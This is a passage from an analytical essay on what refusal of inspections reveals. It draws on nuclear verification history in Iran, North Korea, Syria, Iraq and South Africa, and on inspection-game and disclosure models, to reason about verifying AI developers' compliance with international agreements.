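Some of Iran's refusals are harder to explain. Najafi said in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible", but in February the agency had offered to examine the design of the Isfahan enrichment plant in an office in Tehran. Iran had declared this plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's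 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Damage to the plant doesn't explain refusing a meeting in an office. Iran could still have a more serious innocent reason, fear of another attack, because the design papers might reveal where the plant is.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation", but it still couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It encouraged Iran to consider gradual measures that would let inspectors return. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that, at the Board meeting six days later, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

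Nobody has shown what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency has said it believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site. The danger grows the longer inspectors are away, because Iran has more time to divert the material. But if Iran keeps refusing access for the same reason, another month of refusal is hardly new evidence that it has diverted any.

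### North Korea's waste sites

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Plutonium changes measurably as it ages, and samples taken by inspectors indicated that North Korea had separated some on several occasions. The plutonium also didn't match the waste North Korea said had come from separating it, which suggested that more of both existed elsewhere. American satellite pictures showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like disguised waste stores.

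In February 1993, the agency asked for a special inspection of these two sites. North Korea replied that they were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and also found that the agency could not verify that the country had diverted no nuclear material. Neither finding meant that diversion had occurred, as was also true later in Iran's case.

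North Korea's refusal was stronger evidence than Iran's refusals since 2025 because the request was narrower. The IAEA had already measured a discrepancy and named two sites that might explain it. Military secrecy was a possible excuse, but a government whose declaration was true would have had a great deal to gain from opening two waste stores.

A year later, North Korea also destroyed evidence. It unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that made it impossible to reconstruct where each had been. Inspectors could have used the rods' positions to work out whether they were the reactor's original fuel or replacements, and so whether North Korea might have extracted plutonium from an earlier load. The rods still existed, but they had lost much of their value as a record. An AI developer could do similar damage by keeping its checkpoints but scrambling their step numbers and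 dates.

North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The test doesn't prove what North Korea was hiding in 1993, because it could have made the bomb with plutonium it extracted from the 8,000 rods after the inspectors had gone. Inspectors never got into the two waste sites, and nobody outside North Korea knows for certain how much plutonium it had separated before 1992. The samples are still better evidence that its declaration was false than either the refusal of access or the later bomb.

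### Syria's buried reactor

On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Within weeks, Syria had cleared away the ruins, and it later put up a new building there. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned only in April 2008, from the United States, that the site might have held a reactor. Syria allowed one visit that June, during which inspectors found particles of processed uranium. Syria said that the particles came from Israel's missiles and that the building had been an ordinary military one, and it didn't let the inspectors return.

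The agency thought the missile explanation unlikely. In May 2011, it judged that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, based on its shape and size, its connections to a water supply, and the particles. In June, the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it. Unlike in Iran's case, the Board found the underlying breach itself, even though the ruins were gone and inspectors couldn't go back.

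That finding rested mostly on the pictures and samples. Syria's clearing of the site wasn't conclusive, because armies tidy up after air raids and the agency hadn't yet asked Syria to preserve anything. But if the bombed building had been harmless, Syria would have had a strong motive to show the world the ruins. Syria's refusal also left its own account unsupported, much as Russia's silence did in *Carter*.

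Evidence confirmed the judgment only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In September 2025, the agency reported that samples from one of three other suspected sites contained processed natural uranium. In July 2026, the new Syrian authorities told the agency about a site with nuclear material, and inspectors came in August. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*, they found about 73 tons of uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, and excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor's. The fuel rods filled one of the largest gaps in the 2011 case, the unknown location of the reactor's fuel.

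ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reported that the IAEA can now "establish" that Syria's former government failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a storage site. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the reactor was nearly complete and could have produced material for weapons. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations, but were still waiting for sample results.

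The Board was therefore right about Syria, but confirmation took 15 years and a change of government. In both Syria and North Korea, inspectors already had physical evidence of a particular activity when the lasting refusals began, so these cases can't show how reliable an inference from refusal alone would be. Iraq's obstruction and South Africa's destroyed records show that inferences from obstruction or missing records can be wrong.

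## Obstruction without hidden weapons in Iraq, and South Africa's destroyed records

Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and many governments concluded that it was hiding weapons. The United States led an invasion in March 2003 largely on that ground. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, reported that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. American forces recovered nearly 5,000 chemical munitions over the following years, but these were left over from the 1980s. South Africa destroyed most of the records of its nuclear weapons programme, but inspectors still cleared it.

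### What Iraq hid and what it destroyed

In April 1991, after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Severe economic sanctions would stay in place until it complied. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. Their inspectors had the right to go anywhere and question anyone.

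Iraq's scientists advised a full declaration. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, overruled them and told them to declare only what outsiders already knew. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, inspected both Iraq and South Africa for the IAEA. He writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and mentioned none of the secret work.

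The cover-up failed within weeks. Staff were still taking documents out through the back door as inspectors arrived, and one team photographed a convoy carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in the lecture *Cheaters Dilemma*, puts the convoy at 85 trucks. Iraq denied that the programme existed, then admitted it a few days later. In September, inspectors raided two office buildings and seized thousands of pages. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers.

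Iraqis also drove behind the inspectors' cars and radioed ahead which way the inspectors were going. At the Rashdiya centrifuge laboratory, the scientist Mahdi Obeidi had to strip the building to its frame, remove the topsoil and put up a replica without traces of enriched uranium. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025) takes this from Obeidi's memoirs.

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly did much of what the UN was demanding. It destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it had never declared, by burning them, blowing them up or pouring them into the ground, and it destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed this. It began to admit what it had done in 1992. Several officials independently said the destruction was secret because they had expected an attack if they revealed weapons nobody knew about.

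### How a true statement became unprovable

By then the inspectors were mostly doing accounts:

weapons remaining = weapons made − weapons used − weapons destroyed

Suppose, with invented figures, that Iraq filled 1,000 shells and fired 600. It says it destroyed the other 400, but inspectors can confirm only 250 from the fragments. Iraq may have destroyed or kept the remaining 150, and the accounts look the same either way. Even if Iraq is telling the truth, its word can't prove that the shells were destroyed, because it would say the same thing if it had kept them.

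Iraq's leaders understood the problem too late. In November 1995, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told Saddam that inspectors had proof Iraq had made 200 biological bombs, and that Iraq now had to prove it had destroyed them. Braut-Hegghammer calls the secret destruction the "original sin" because nobody could fully verify afterwards how much had been destroyed.

Some useful records survived, but Iraq hid them because they would have exposed other activities. Papers on how it had used up and destroyed its Scud missile propellant would have helped to account for its missiles, but they would also have shown that Iraq had made its own oxidizer, a propellant ingredient, before 1991. An AI developer would be in the same position if the logs that cleared it of an over-limit run also showed that it had trained smaller models on stolen data.

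The gap in the 1991 accounts also provided very little evidence about whether Iraq had since rearmed. It would have existed in 2002 whether or not Iraq had built anything new, so its likelihood ratio for a revived programme was close to 1.

### Why obstruct with so little left to hide?

The best-known explanation for Iraq's obstruction is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, a strategy that theorists have since modelled formally. The Iraq Survey Group judged that he believed chemical weapons had halted Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his arsenal had stopped the coalition from advancing beyond Kuwait in 1991, according to findings reproduced in emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein* (2009). In American custody in 2004, Saddam said he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States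 would respond to his keeping inspectors out.

Valuing weapons is a long way from pretending to have them, though. Kelley rejects the theory because Iraq's government insisted that all nuclear activity had stopped and offered every assistance to prove it. Pauly, who worked from recordings of Saddam's meetings with his advisers, found no new evidence for it. Inspectors had suggested the Iranian explanation as early as 1992, and Braut-Hegghammer points out that some of the same people took part in the investigation after 2003. They may have found what they already expected. (A bluff of this kind is possible in AI too. A developer could refuse tests because its model is much weaker than its rivals and investors believe.)

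Another possibility, argued by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, is that Iraq obstructed inspections in the late 1990s to shield the security organisations that kept Saddam alive and in power. UNSCOM suspected these organisations of hiding weapons and targeted them directly from 1996. Inspections could have shown governments that wanted Saddam gone how he was guarded. Koblentz bases his argument on captured Iraqi records and interviews with former inspectors.

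The fear was reasonable, since according to Kelley, UNSCOM let some of its missile inspectors plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with their mandate, which ruined its reputation. Koblentz's explanation also fits the later disputes, which were often about palaces and security offices. Inspectors who got into the palaces in 1998 found no weapons factories. But the explanation doesn't cover 1991, when Iraq was hiding a real nuclear programme. The AI counterpart would be a developer that keeps inspectors away from the systems guarding its model weights because it suspects some inspectors of working for a rival.

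Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, gives a third explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the article behind her lecture. Iraq's leaders believed that admitting more past lies would make the Security Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but that the sanctions would also stay if they kept denying everything.

Iraq's leaders faced this dilemma in 1995, when inspectors had good evidence of a biological weapons programme. Aziz wanted to admit it. Kamel objected that Iraq had concealed the biological weapons within its declarations about chemical ones, so an admission would reopen every file. They compromised, and in July Iraq admitted making large quantities of biological agents but denied ever putting them into weapons, a denial hardly anyone could believe.

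In August, Kamel defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials didn't know what he would reveal, so they packed hidden documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. The CIA later accepted that Iraq was genuinely trying to disclose what it had hidden while saving face. At the time, the episode strengthened the belief that Iraq was expert at deception and confessed only when caught. Jafar Jafar, a leading Iraqi nuclear scientist quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), recalled that "one cover-up led to another, and another".

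Braut-Hegghammer also found that the leaders couldn't make their own officials cooperate. Ministers spent hours pleading with staff who didn't believe the order to help inspectors was genuine. Some people hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. Even senior officials doubted Saddam when he told them Iraq had no weapons left.

### Where the explanations conflict

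The Iraq Survey Group treated Iraqi strategy as Saddam's alone. That is hard to reconcile with Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that officials ignored orders from the top, although a dictator can set the aims and still fail to control how officials handle records.

Pauly builds on Braut-Hegghammer's work but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view, the United States never convinced Iraq that compliance would end the punishment. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright openly disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq met its weapons obligations. The next year, Congress made it official policy to seek Saddam's overthrow. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. At another meeting in 1998, he assured them that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw". The inspectors left that December,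 just before American and British air strikes.

The Iraq Survey Group depended heavily on interviews with captured officials, who had reasons to please their captors or to make a disaster look like a strategy. The recordings and internal letters are better evidence because they weren't made for investigators, but they can't rule out a bluff that Saddam kept to himself. On balance, fear of punishment best explains the years up to 1995, and the protection of Saddam's security explains a good deal of what came later. The theory about Iran became the most popular explanation but has the least support.

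All of them give a government without current weapons a reason to obstruct. In terms of the odds rule, the share of compliant parties that refused was much higher than foreign governments assumed.

### How the obstruction misled

At first, it was sound to infer from Iraq's obstruction that it was hiding something. Iraq was concealing a nuclear programme in 1991, and Saddam had ordered the centrifuge work to resume after the war. That October, the CIA judged that Iraq was obstructing more to preserve future options than from fear of revealing "past indiscretions". Braut-Hegghammer calls this judgement sensible for its time, but says that nobody seriously revisited it. By 1993, Obeidi, who had carried out part of the deception, had concluded that the deception was no longer preserving much of a programme.

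An internal CIA review, quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), found that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed. Most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate. Because Iraq's outward behaviour had changed only a little, the analysts kept interpreting it in light of its past lies.

Eventually almost anything Iraq did looked like evidence of guilt, whether it hid documents or handed them over. In 2002, officials told guards never to mention nerve gas, to avoid misunderstandings, and outsiders took such precautions as signs that Iraq was removing evidence. Treating both refusal and cooperation as evidence of guilt breaks a basic rule of probability. If refusing access raises the probability of a breach, granting access must lower it, because the two resulting probabilities have to average out to the starting one. Of the 1,000 hypothetical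 developers, 600 granted full access, and only 40 of those were violators, or just under 7%, compared with 20% of the whole group.

A party's disclosures can be damning. The 1995 documents revealed biological warheads that the UN hadn't suspected, so it was fair to wonder what else Iraq had not disclosed. By the same reasoning, Iraq's much fuller cooperation in 2002 and 2003 should have counted in its favour. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, said afterwards that letting inspectors back in had been a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles (PBS, 2004).

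With that cooperation, inspectors traced some suspicious aluminium tubes to a rocket project and some magnets to loudspeakers. Iraq also opened the files of trading companies that American officials and newspapers had linked to a nuclear programme. French specialists copied the companies' hard drives, computed a digital fingerprint of each copy and left a second, sealed copy with the Iraqis, so that neither side could alter the data unnoticed. The same method would work for an AI developer's training logs. Kelley reports that the searches found no nuclear-related transaction. The UN pulled the search teams out in early March 2003 because war was about to begin.

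### How inspectors cleared South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, then dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Building them broke no treaty. Its first declaration to the IAEA included a large stock of highly enriched uranium, but the country had no duty to explain what the uranium was for. In September 1992, the agency reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium accounts of two enrichment plants.

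President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993 and invited the inspectors to examine it. *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing* reports that the government said it had already destroyed all the weapon components, along with the drawings and computer software. Even this unusually cooperative state had kept quiet for two years. Waldo Stumpf, the head of its Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

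**Access and interviews.** South Africa issued a standing invitation to every site connected with the programme and offered to consider others case by case. It granted every request and let inspectors talk to the people who had done the work. This was managed access, with only two exceptions, both agreed beforehand: the foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution, and the military systems for delivering the weapons. Kelley, who investigated the weapons himself, considered these limits reasonable and said they didn't prevent an answer.

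In the last years of apartheid, the state systematically destroyed sensitive documents on a massive scale, but Harris's *South Africa, Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy* notes that some of the nuclear record survived. South African History Online says officials opened thousands of pages to help inspectors reconstruct the production of bomb material. Inspectors also had access to closed plants and their old operating records, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995).

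**Material accounting.** Old production logs are useful because enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium-235. It only concentrates it, so

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235. In an invented example, a plant's logs show that it took in 21.8 tonnes of natural uranium and left waste containing 0.3% uranium-235. The plant could then have made about 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. If the waste actually contained 0.25%, the plant could have made 112 kilograms, so a small error in measuring the waste could hide 12 kilograms of bomb material. This is why inspectors kept working on drums of waste and contaminated filters for years.

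Inspectors can compare a total calculated this way with the uranium they can weigh. South Africa had dismantled its weapons but kept the uranium. After counting the material from the weapons, the IAEA could conclude by September 1993 that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made was consistent with the declared amount. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director general, describes this in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014).

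In August 1994, the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The weapons investigation took only about 30 person-days in the field, in addition to the hundreds spent on the uranium accounts. In Iraq, nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995. Still, the agency didn't formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or properly accounted for.

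The result is not perfect proof, because the weapons were gone and inspectors had to rely on indirect evidence of what they had looked like and how South Africa had destroyed them. Kelley says only that the declarations about weapons proved true "as far as could be determined", and adds that the IAEA wrote its summary reports partly to support South Africa's wish for a clean bill of health. The work would also be hard to check again. The IAEA lost its own files on the daily inspections in the late 1990s, even though it had no violation to hide, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

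### What made the difference

The most important difference was what inspectors could still measure. South Africa destroyed drawings and weapon parts but kept the uranium, which is the hardest ingredient to obtain and the one inspectors know how to count. Inspectors could also count Iraq's nuclear material, and they had accounted for its highly enriched uranium by the end of 1992. The lasting gaps were in Iraq's chemical, biological and missile accounts, where it had destroyed both the items and the proof. The nearest AI equivalent of the uranium is chip time, because a developer can't use the same hour of a chip's full capacity twice, whereas it can copy or delete a model's weights.

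South Africa also had much less to lose by confessing. It made its main admission all at once, the conduct it admitted had broken no treaty, and other governments welcomed the admission. Iraq made its admissions piece by piece under pressure, and each one revealed an earlier lie and seemed to delay sanctions relief further.

The two countries' reputations affected how people read similar evidence. Inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a South African test site, traced it to contamination in a workshop and accepted that explanation. In Iraq, several samples falsely suggested forbidden activity because the IAEA had contaminated them, and the results led to accusations before anyone found the mistake.

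## How inspection rules change who refuses

South Africa opened its nuclear sites when it had little to lose by confessing, while Iraq obstructed inspectors partly because it expected punishment whatever it did. Inspection rules determine many of the consequences of cooperating or refusing, so they also affect who refuses and how much others can infer from a refusal. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, makes this connection precise. Nobody has measured these consequences for AI developers, so the numbers below are invented unless attributed to a named source.

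### The inspection game

An inspection game has an inspector, who would rather not spend money on visits, and an inspectee, who might gain by breaking a rule. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced such games in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor their arms control agreements. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

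In the example of the undeclared training run, we assume for now that the developer can't refuse an inspection and that an inspection always finds the run. The inspecting body loses 10 whenever it inspects, another 20 if it catches a run, and 100 if it misses one. The developer gains 25 if its run isn't caught and loses 100 if it is. Each cell lists the inspecting body's result first and the developer's second.

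| | Developer complies | Developer makes the run |
|---|---|---|
| Body inspects | −10, 0 | −30, −100 |
| Body doesn't inspect | 0, 0 | −100, 25 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the body always inspects, the developer complies, and the body is then wasting its money. If it stops inspecting, the developer makes the run. The only equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, has both sides choosing at random. The body must inspect with a probability *i* that leaves the developer indifferent between complying and making the run:

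−100*i* + 25(1 − *i*) = 0, so *i* = 20%

The developer must make the run with a probability *v* that leaves the body indifferent between inspecting and staying at home:

−10(1 − *v*) − 30*v* = −100*v*, so *v* = 12.5%

The developer's penalty doesn't appear in the second equation, so doubling it to 200 leaves the developer violating as often as before, while the body inspects only 11% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies such a game to auditing AI systems, notes that this "paradox of penalties" holds only partly in laboratory experiments. Higher punishments reduced inspection, but offenders also responded to them more than the theory predicts.

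The body does much better if it can commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than 20% of the time, and the developer believes it, the developer complies and the body's average loss falls from 12.5 to about 2. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces to Maschler's work in the 1960s. An AI inspectorate with a published inspection rate and a protected budget could make this commitment, but one that has to ask for money before each visit probably couldn't.

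In Dresher's original game, the inspector spreads a few visits over a longer period, and the inspectee can count them. Suppose inspectors have two visits for six weeks and can catch a violation only in the week it happens, and that a violator loses as much if caught as it gains if not. By von Stengel's formula, the inspectors should visit in the first week with a probability of 6/22, or 27%. That is less than the 33% they would get by spreading two visits evenly over six weeks, because an unused visit still deters violations.

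Ticket inspection on Munich's public transport provides a rough test of the theory. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) calculates that the operator should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and that the fines should then just cover the cost of the checks. The actual rate of checks roughly matched the calculation, but the income from fines did not. In 1997, the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before the checks began, an advantage shared by a developer that can see an inspection coming.

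### Adding the choice to refuse

Now let the developer refuse, and let access cost any developer 30 in exposed secrets. A proven breach still costs 100. Inspections are no longer perfect: they catch 70% of violators and wrongly convict 2% of compliant developers. The expected cost of granting access is then

- for a compliant developer, 30 + 0.02 × 100 = 32
- for a violator, 30 + 0.70 × 100 = 100

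A developer compares the expected loss from allowing an inspection with the expected penalty for refusing, which includes fines, lost contracts and adverse findings, each multiplied by its probability. If the expected penalty is below 32, every developer refuses, so a refusal doesn't help distinguish violators from compliant developers. Between 32 and 100, only violators refuse, so a refusal identifies a violator. Above 100, nobody refuses, and inspections catch 70% of violators.

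The lowest range resembles the position of states before the International Court of Justice. Because the Court can do little more than take "formal note" of a refusal, innocent states can refuse as freely as guilty ones. On this view, the Court's reluctance to infer much from refusals results from its weak powers.

Only violators refuse inspection when the penalty for refusing falls within a certain range. The range starts at a compliant developer's expected loss from inspection, and its width is the penalty for a breach multiplied by the difference between the conviction rates for violators and compliant developers, here 100 × 0.68 = 68. If managed access cuts the loss from exposed secrets from 30 to 5, the range moves from 32–100 to 7–75. At a penalty of 20, every developer would refuse full access, but only violators would refuse managed access. If the agreed limits also mean that inspectors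 catch only 40% of violators, the range shrinks to 7–45. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access to data centres can often replace technical verification tools that aren't yet feasible. Physical access is also likely to expose more secrets, so until those tools exist, the penalty for refusing will have to be higher to make compliant developers let inspectors in.

The 70% should also be the detection rate for the method a violator would choose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of overlapping checks, but points out that a rational violator will choose the method that the system is least likely to catch. If inspectors catch 90% of hidden chips but only 20% of forbidden runs disguised as permitted ones, violators will disguise their runs. The revealing range is then only 32–50.

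Penalties that make refusals easy to interpret deter breaches less well than higher penalties do. With a penalty of 50 for refusing, a violator refuses and pays 50, while a compliant developer grants access at a cost of 32. Breaking the rule costs only 18 more than obeying it, so any developer that expects to gain more than 18 from the run will go ahead. A penalty above 100 raises the difference to 68, but then no developer refuses access.

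The cost of refusing also depends partly on what a tribunal infers from a refusal, which in turn depends on who refuses. Suppose there is no separate fine, 20% of developers are violators, and the tribunal convicts whenever a breach is more likely than not. If everyone refuses, the probability that a given refuser is a violator stays at 20%, so the tribunal acquits. Refusing then costs nothing, and everyone keeps refusing. But if the tribunal treats a refusal as proof of a breach, refusing costs 100. Compliant developers then grant access, which saves them 68. Violators lose 100 either way, so they may as well refuse, and if they do, the tribunal's inference is correct. Both outcomes are self-sustaining, and which one occurs depends on what developers expect. An inspecting body therefore has another reason to announce early how it will treat a refusal.

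### When some secrets are worth more than others

The second outcome works so neatly only because every developer has equally valuable secrets. Suppose instead that access would expose secrets worth 10 at 60% of developers, 40 at 30% of them, and 120 at the remaining 10%. The average is still 30, and the mix is the same among violators and compliant developers. Access now costs compliant developers 12, 42 or 122, and violators 80, 110 or 190. For the 200 violators and 800 compliant developers used earlier, the results are:

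| Expected penalty for refusing | Violators who refuse | Compliant developers who refuse | Probability that a refuser is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 20 | 200 | 320 | 38% |
| 50 | 200 | 80 | 71% |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| 115 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 150 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

When all secrets were worth 30, a penalty of 50 made a refusal conclusive evidence of a violation. Here, where the value of secrets varies, the same penalty leaves a 29% chance that the refuser is innocent. Raising the penalty from 50 to 115 makes a refusal worthless as evidence, because most violators then admit the inspectors, who may not find the violation. Those who still refuse are the developers with the most valuable secrets, whether or not they broke the rule. A penalty of 150 gets the compliant developers among them to accept inspection, but this costs each of them 122.

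In reality, violators may be more common from the start among the developers with the most valuable secrets, because those developers are often the most able to carry out a very large training run. A tribunal would have to allow for that before it considered the refusal, or it would count the same fact twice.

Even recent models of AI agreements leave out the harm from exposed secrets. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two rival countries. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive. In Gan's main example, the countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, they can't sustain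 it at all. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can endanger a country. If that danger grew in step with monitoring and were as large as the resource cost, it would have the same effect in Gan's example as doubling that cost, and the countries couldn't sustain the pause.

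### Unraveling, and what stops it

A developer that holds records can choose whether to produce them. Suppose the quality of its records ranges from 0, which is damning, to 1, which fully clears the developer, with every value equally likely. Inspectors can check any record they receive. If they receive none, they assume the average quality of all the records that developers in this position fail to produce.

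Suppose every developer has records, and their quality is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If nobody produces them, inspectors assume the average, 0.5. Developers with records better than 0.5 therefore gain by producing them, which lowers the average among those still silent to 0.25. Developers above 0.25 then produce theirs, lowering the average to 0.125, and so on until inspectors treat silence as the worst case. Economists call this "unraveling". Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, credits the result to Grossman and Milgrom, who published it separately in 1981. It supports an adverse inference without relying on a fine or a duty to disclose.

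Unraveling stops if some developers have honestly lost their records and can't prove it, because a developer with unfavorable records can then pass for one with none. Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers who may or may not have news to report. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, likewise found that only part of the news comes out when investors can't tell a manager who knows nothing from one hiding bad news.

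To find where disclosure stops, let *p* be the probability that a developer's records survive, and suppose developers that still have them produce only those better than a threshold *T*. The silent developers are then of two kinds. A share 1 − *p* have lost their records, which would have averaged 1/2. A share *pT* are withholding theirs, which average *T*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so *T* has to equal the average for the whole silent group:

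*T* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pT*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

Multiplying out gives

*pT*² + 2(1 − *p*)*T* − (1 − *p*) = 0

If *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*, the positive solution is

*T* = *s* / (1 + *s*)

*s* is also both the share of all developers that stay silent and the share of silent developers that have lost their records.

| Chance that records survive | Developers disclose above | Share that stay silent | Share of the silent that are withholding |
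|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |

Even when only 1% of developers lose their records, a tenth of those who produce nothing have lost their records rather than withheld them. "Withheld" here means only that the developer has records it would rather not show, which might reveal something embarrassing that isn't a breach. Better record-keeping means fewer developers lose their records, but inspectors judge those who do more harshly. When 50% of developers still have their records, inspectors judge a developer that lost its records as if those records had a quality of 0.41, close to the true average of 0.5. When 99% still have them, inspectors assume a quality of 0.09.

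A disclosure cost also stops the unraveling, even if all records survive. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows that the threshold minus the cost must equal the average of the withheld records. On the 0-to-1 scale, the threshold is therefore twice the cost. If producing logs exposes secrets worth 0.1, developers with records below 0.2 will withhold them, so inspectors who treat silence as a zero will be too severe.

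Penalties for withholding can also backfire. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller who hides bad news about an asset may later have to compensate the buyer. In a wide range of cases, higher compensation leads to less disclosure, because buyers who expect to get money back will pay more for an asset about which the seller has said nothing. This probably wouldn't apply to a fine that a developer pays to a regulator, since the fine doesn't make the missing logs worth more to anyone. It might apply to an agreement under which a state caught hiding records compensates its rivals, who could then be less suspicious of silence.

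The evidence for these models is mixed. Smith reports that company managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps to earn a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. Developers with similar motives would hand over unfavourable records even where they could hide them, so fewer developers with something to hide would stay silent than the table suggests.

### When the secret is weakness

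*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small country that may not want inspectors to find out it is unarmed, because a big country might then attack it. The developers considered so far, by contrast, want inspectors to know when they have nothing to hide. The small country first decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. The big country's leader may be a dove, who doesn't want to attack, a hawk, who attacks anyway, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small country seems weak enough. There is also a small chance that the small country's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists.

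This last possibility prevents unraveling. An armed country has reason to reveal its weapons, since that would frighten off opportunists, but doing so invites an attack if the big country believes that only a crazy leader would reveal them. The model therefore has an equilibrium in which nobody admits inspectors, because unarmed countries want to hide their weakness and armed ones don't want to look crazy.

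In another equilibrium, all small countries try to arm. Those that succeed admit inspectors to prove it, and those that fail refuse. A refusal therefore shows that a country has no weapons, the opposite of the usual inference that it is hiding them.

Inspections can encourage the breach that inspectors are looking for. A country that can hide its weakness has less need of real weapons, so if weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity leads fewer countries to build them. The big country can't get the same benefit by promising not to attack an unarmed country, because the promise wouldn't be credible. Baliga and Sjöström give Saddam Hussein's Iraq as an example, although the later record supports a bluff less than any other explanation of Iraq's obstruction. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, finds conditions under which a country stays ambiguous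 because one rival would attack it for being weak and another for growing strong.

Hummel's version may fit AI companies better, since investors can punish a company for a weak model and regulators can punish it for a dangerous one. Between states, the reversed inference would hold only if a rival were willing to exploit a gap in AI capabilities as soon as it learned of one. That seems possible in a military race, but much less likely in an ordinary regulatory inspection whose results stay confidential.

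### A right to silence that helps the innocent

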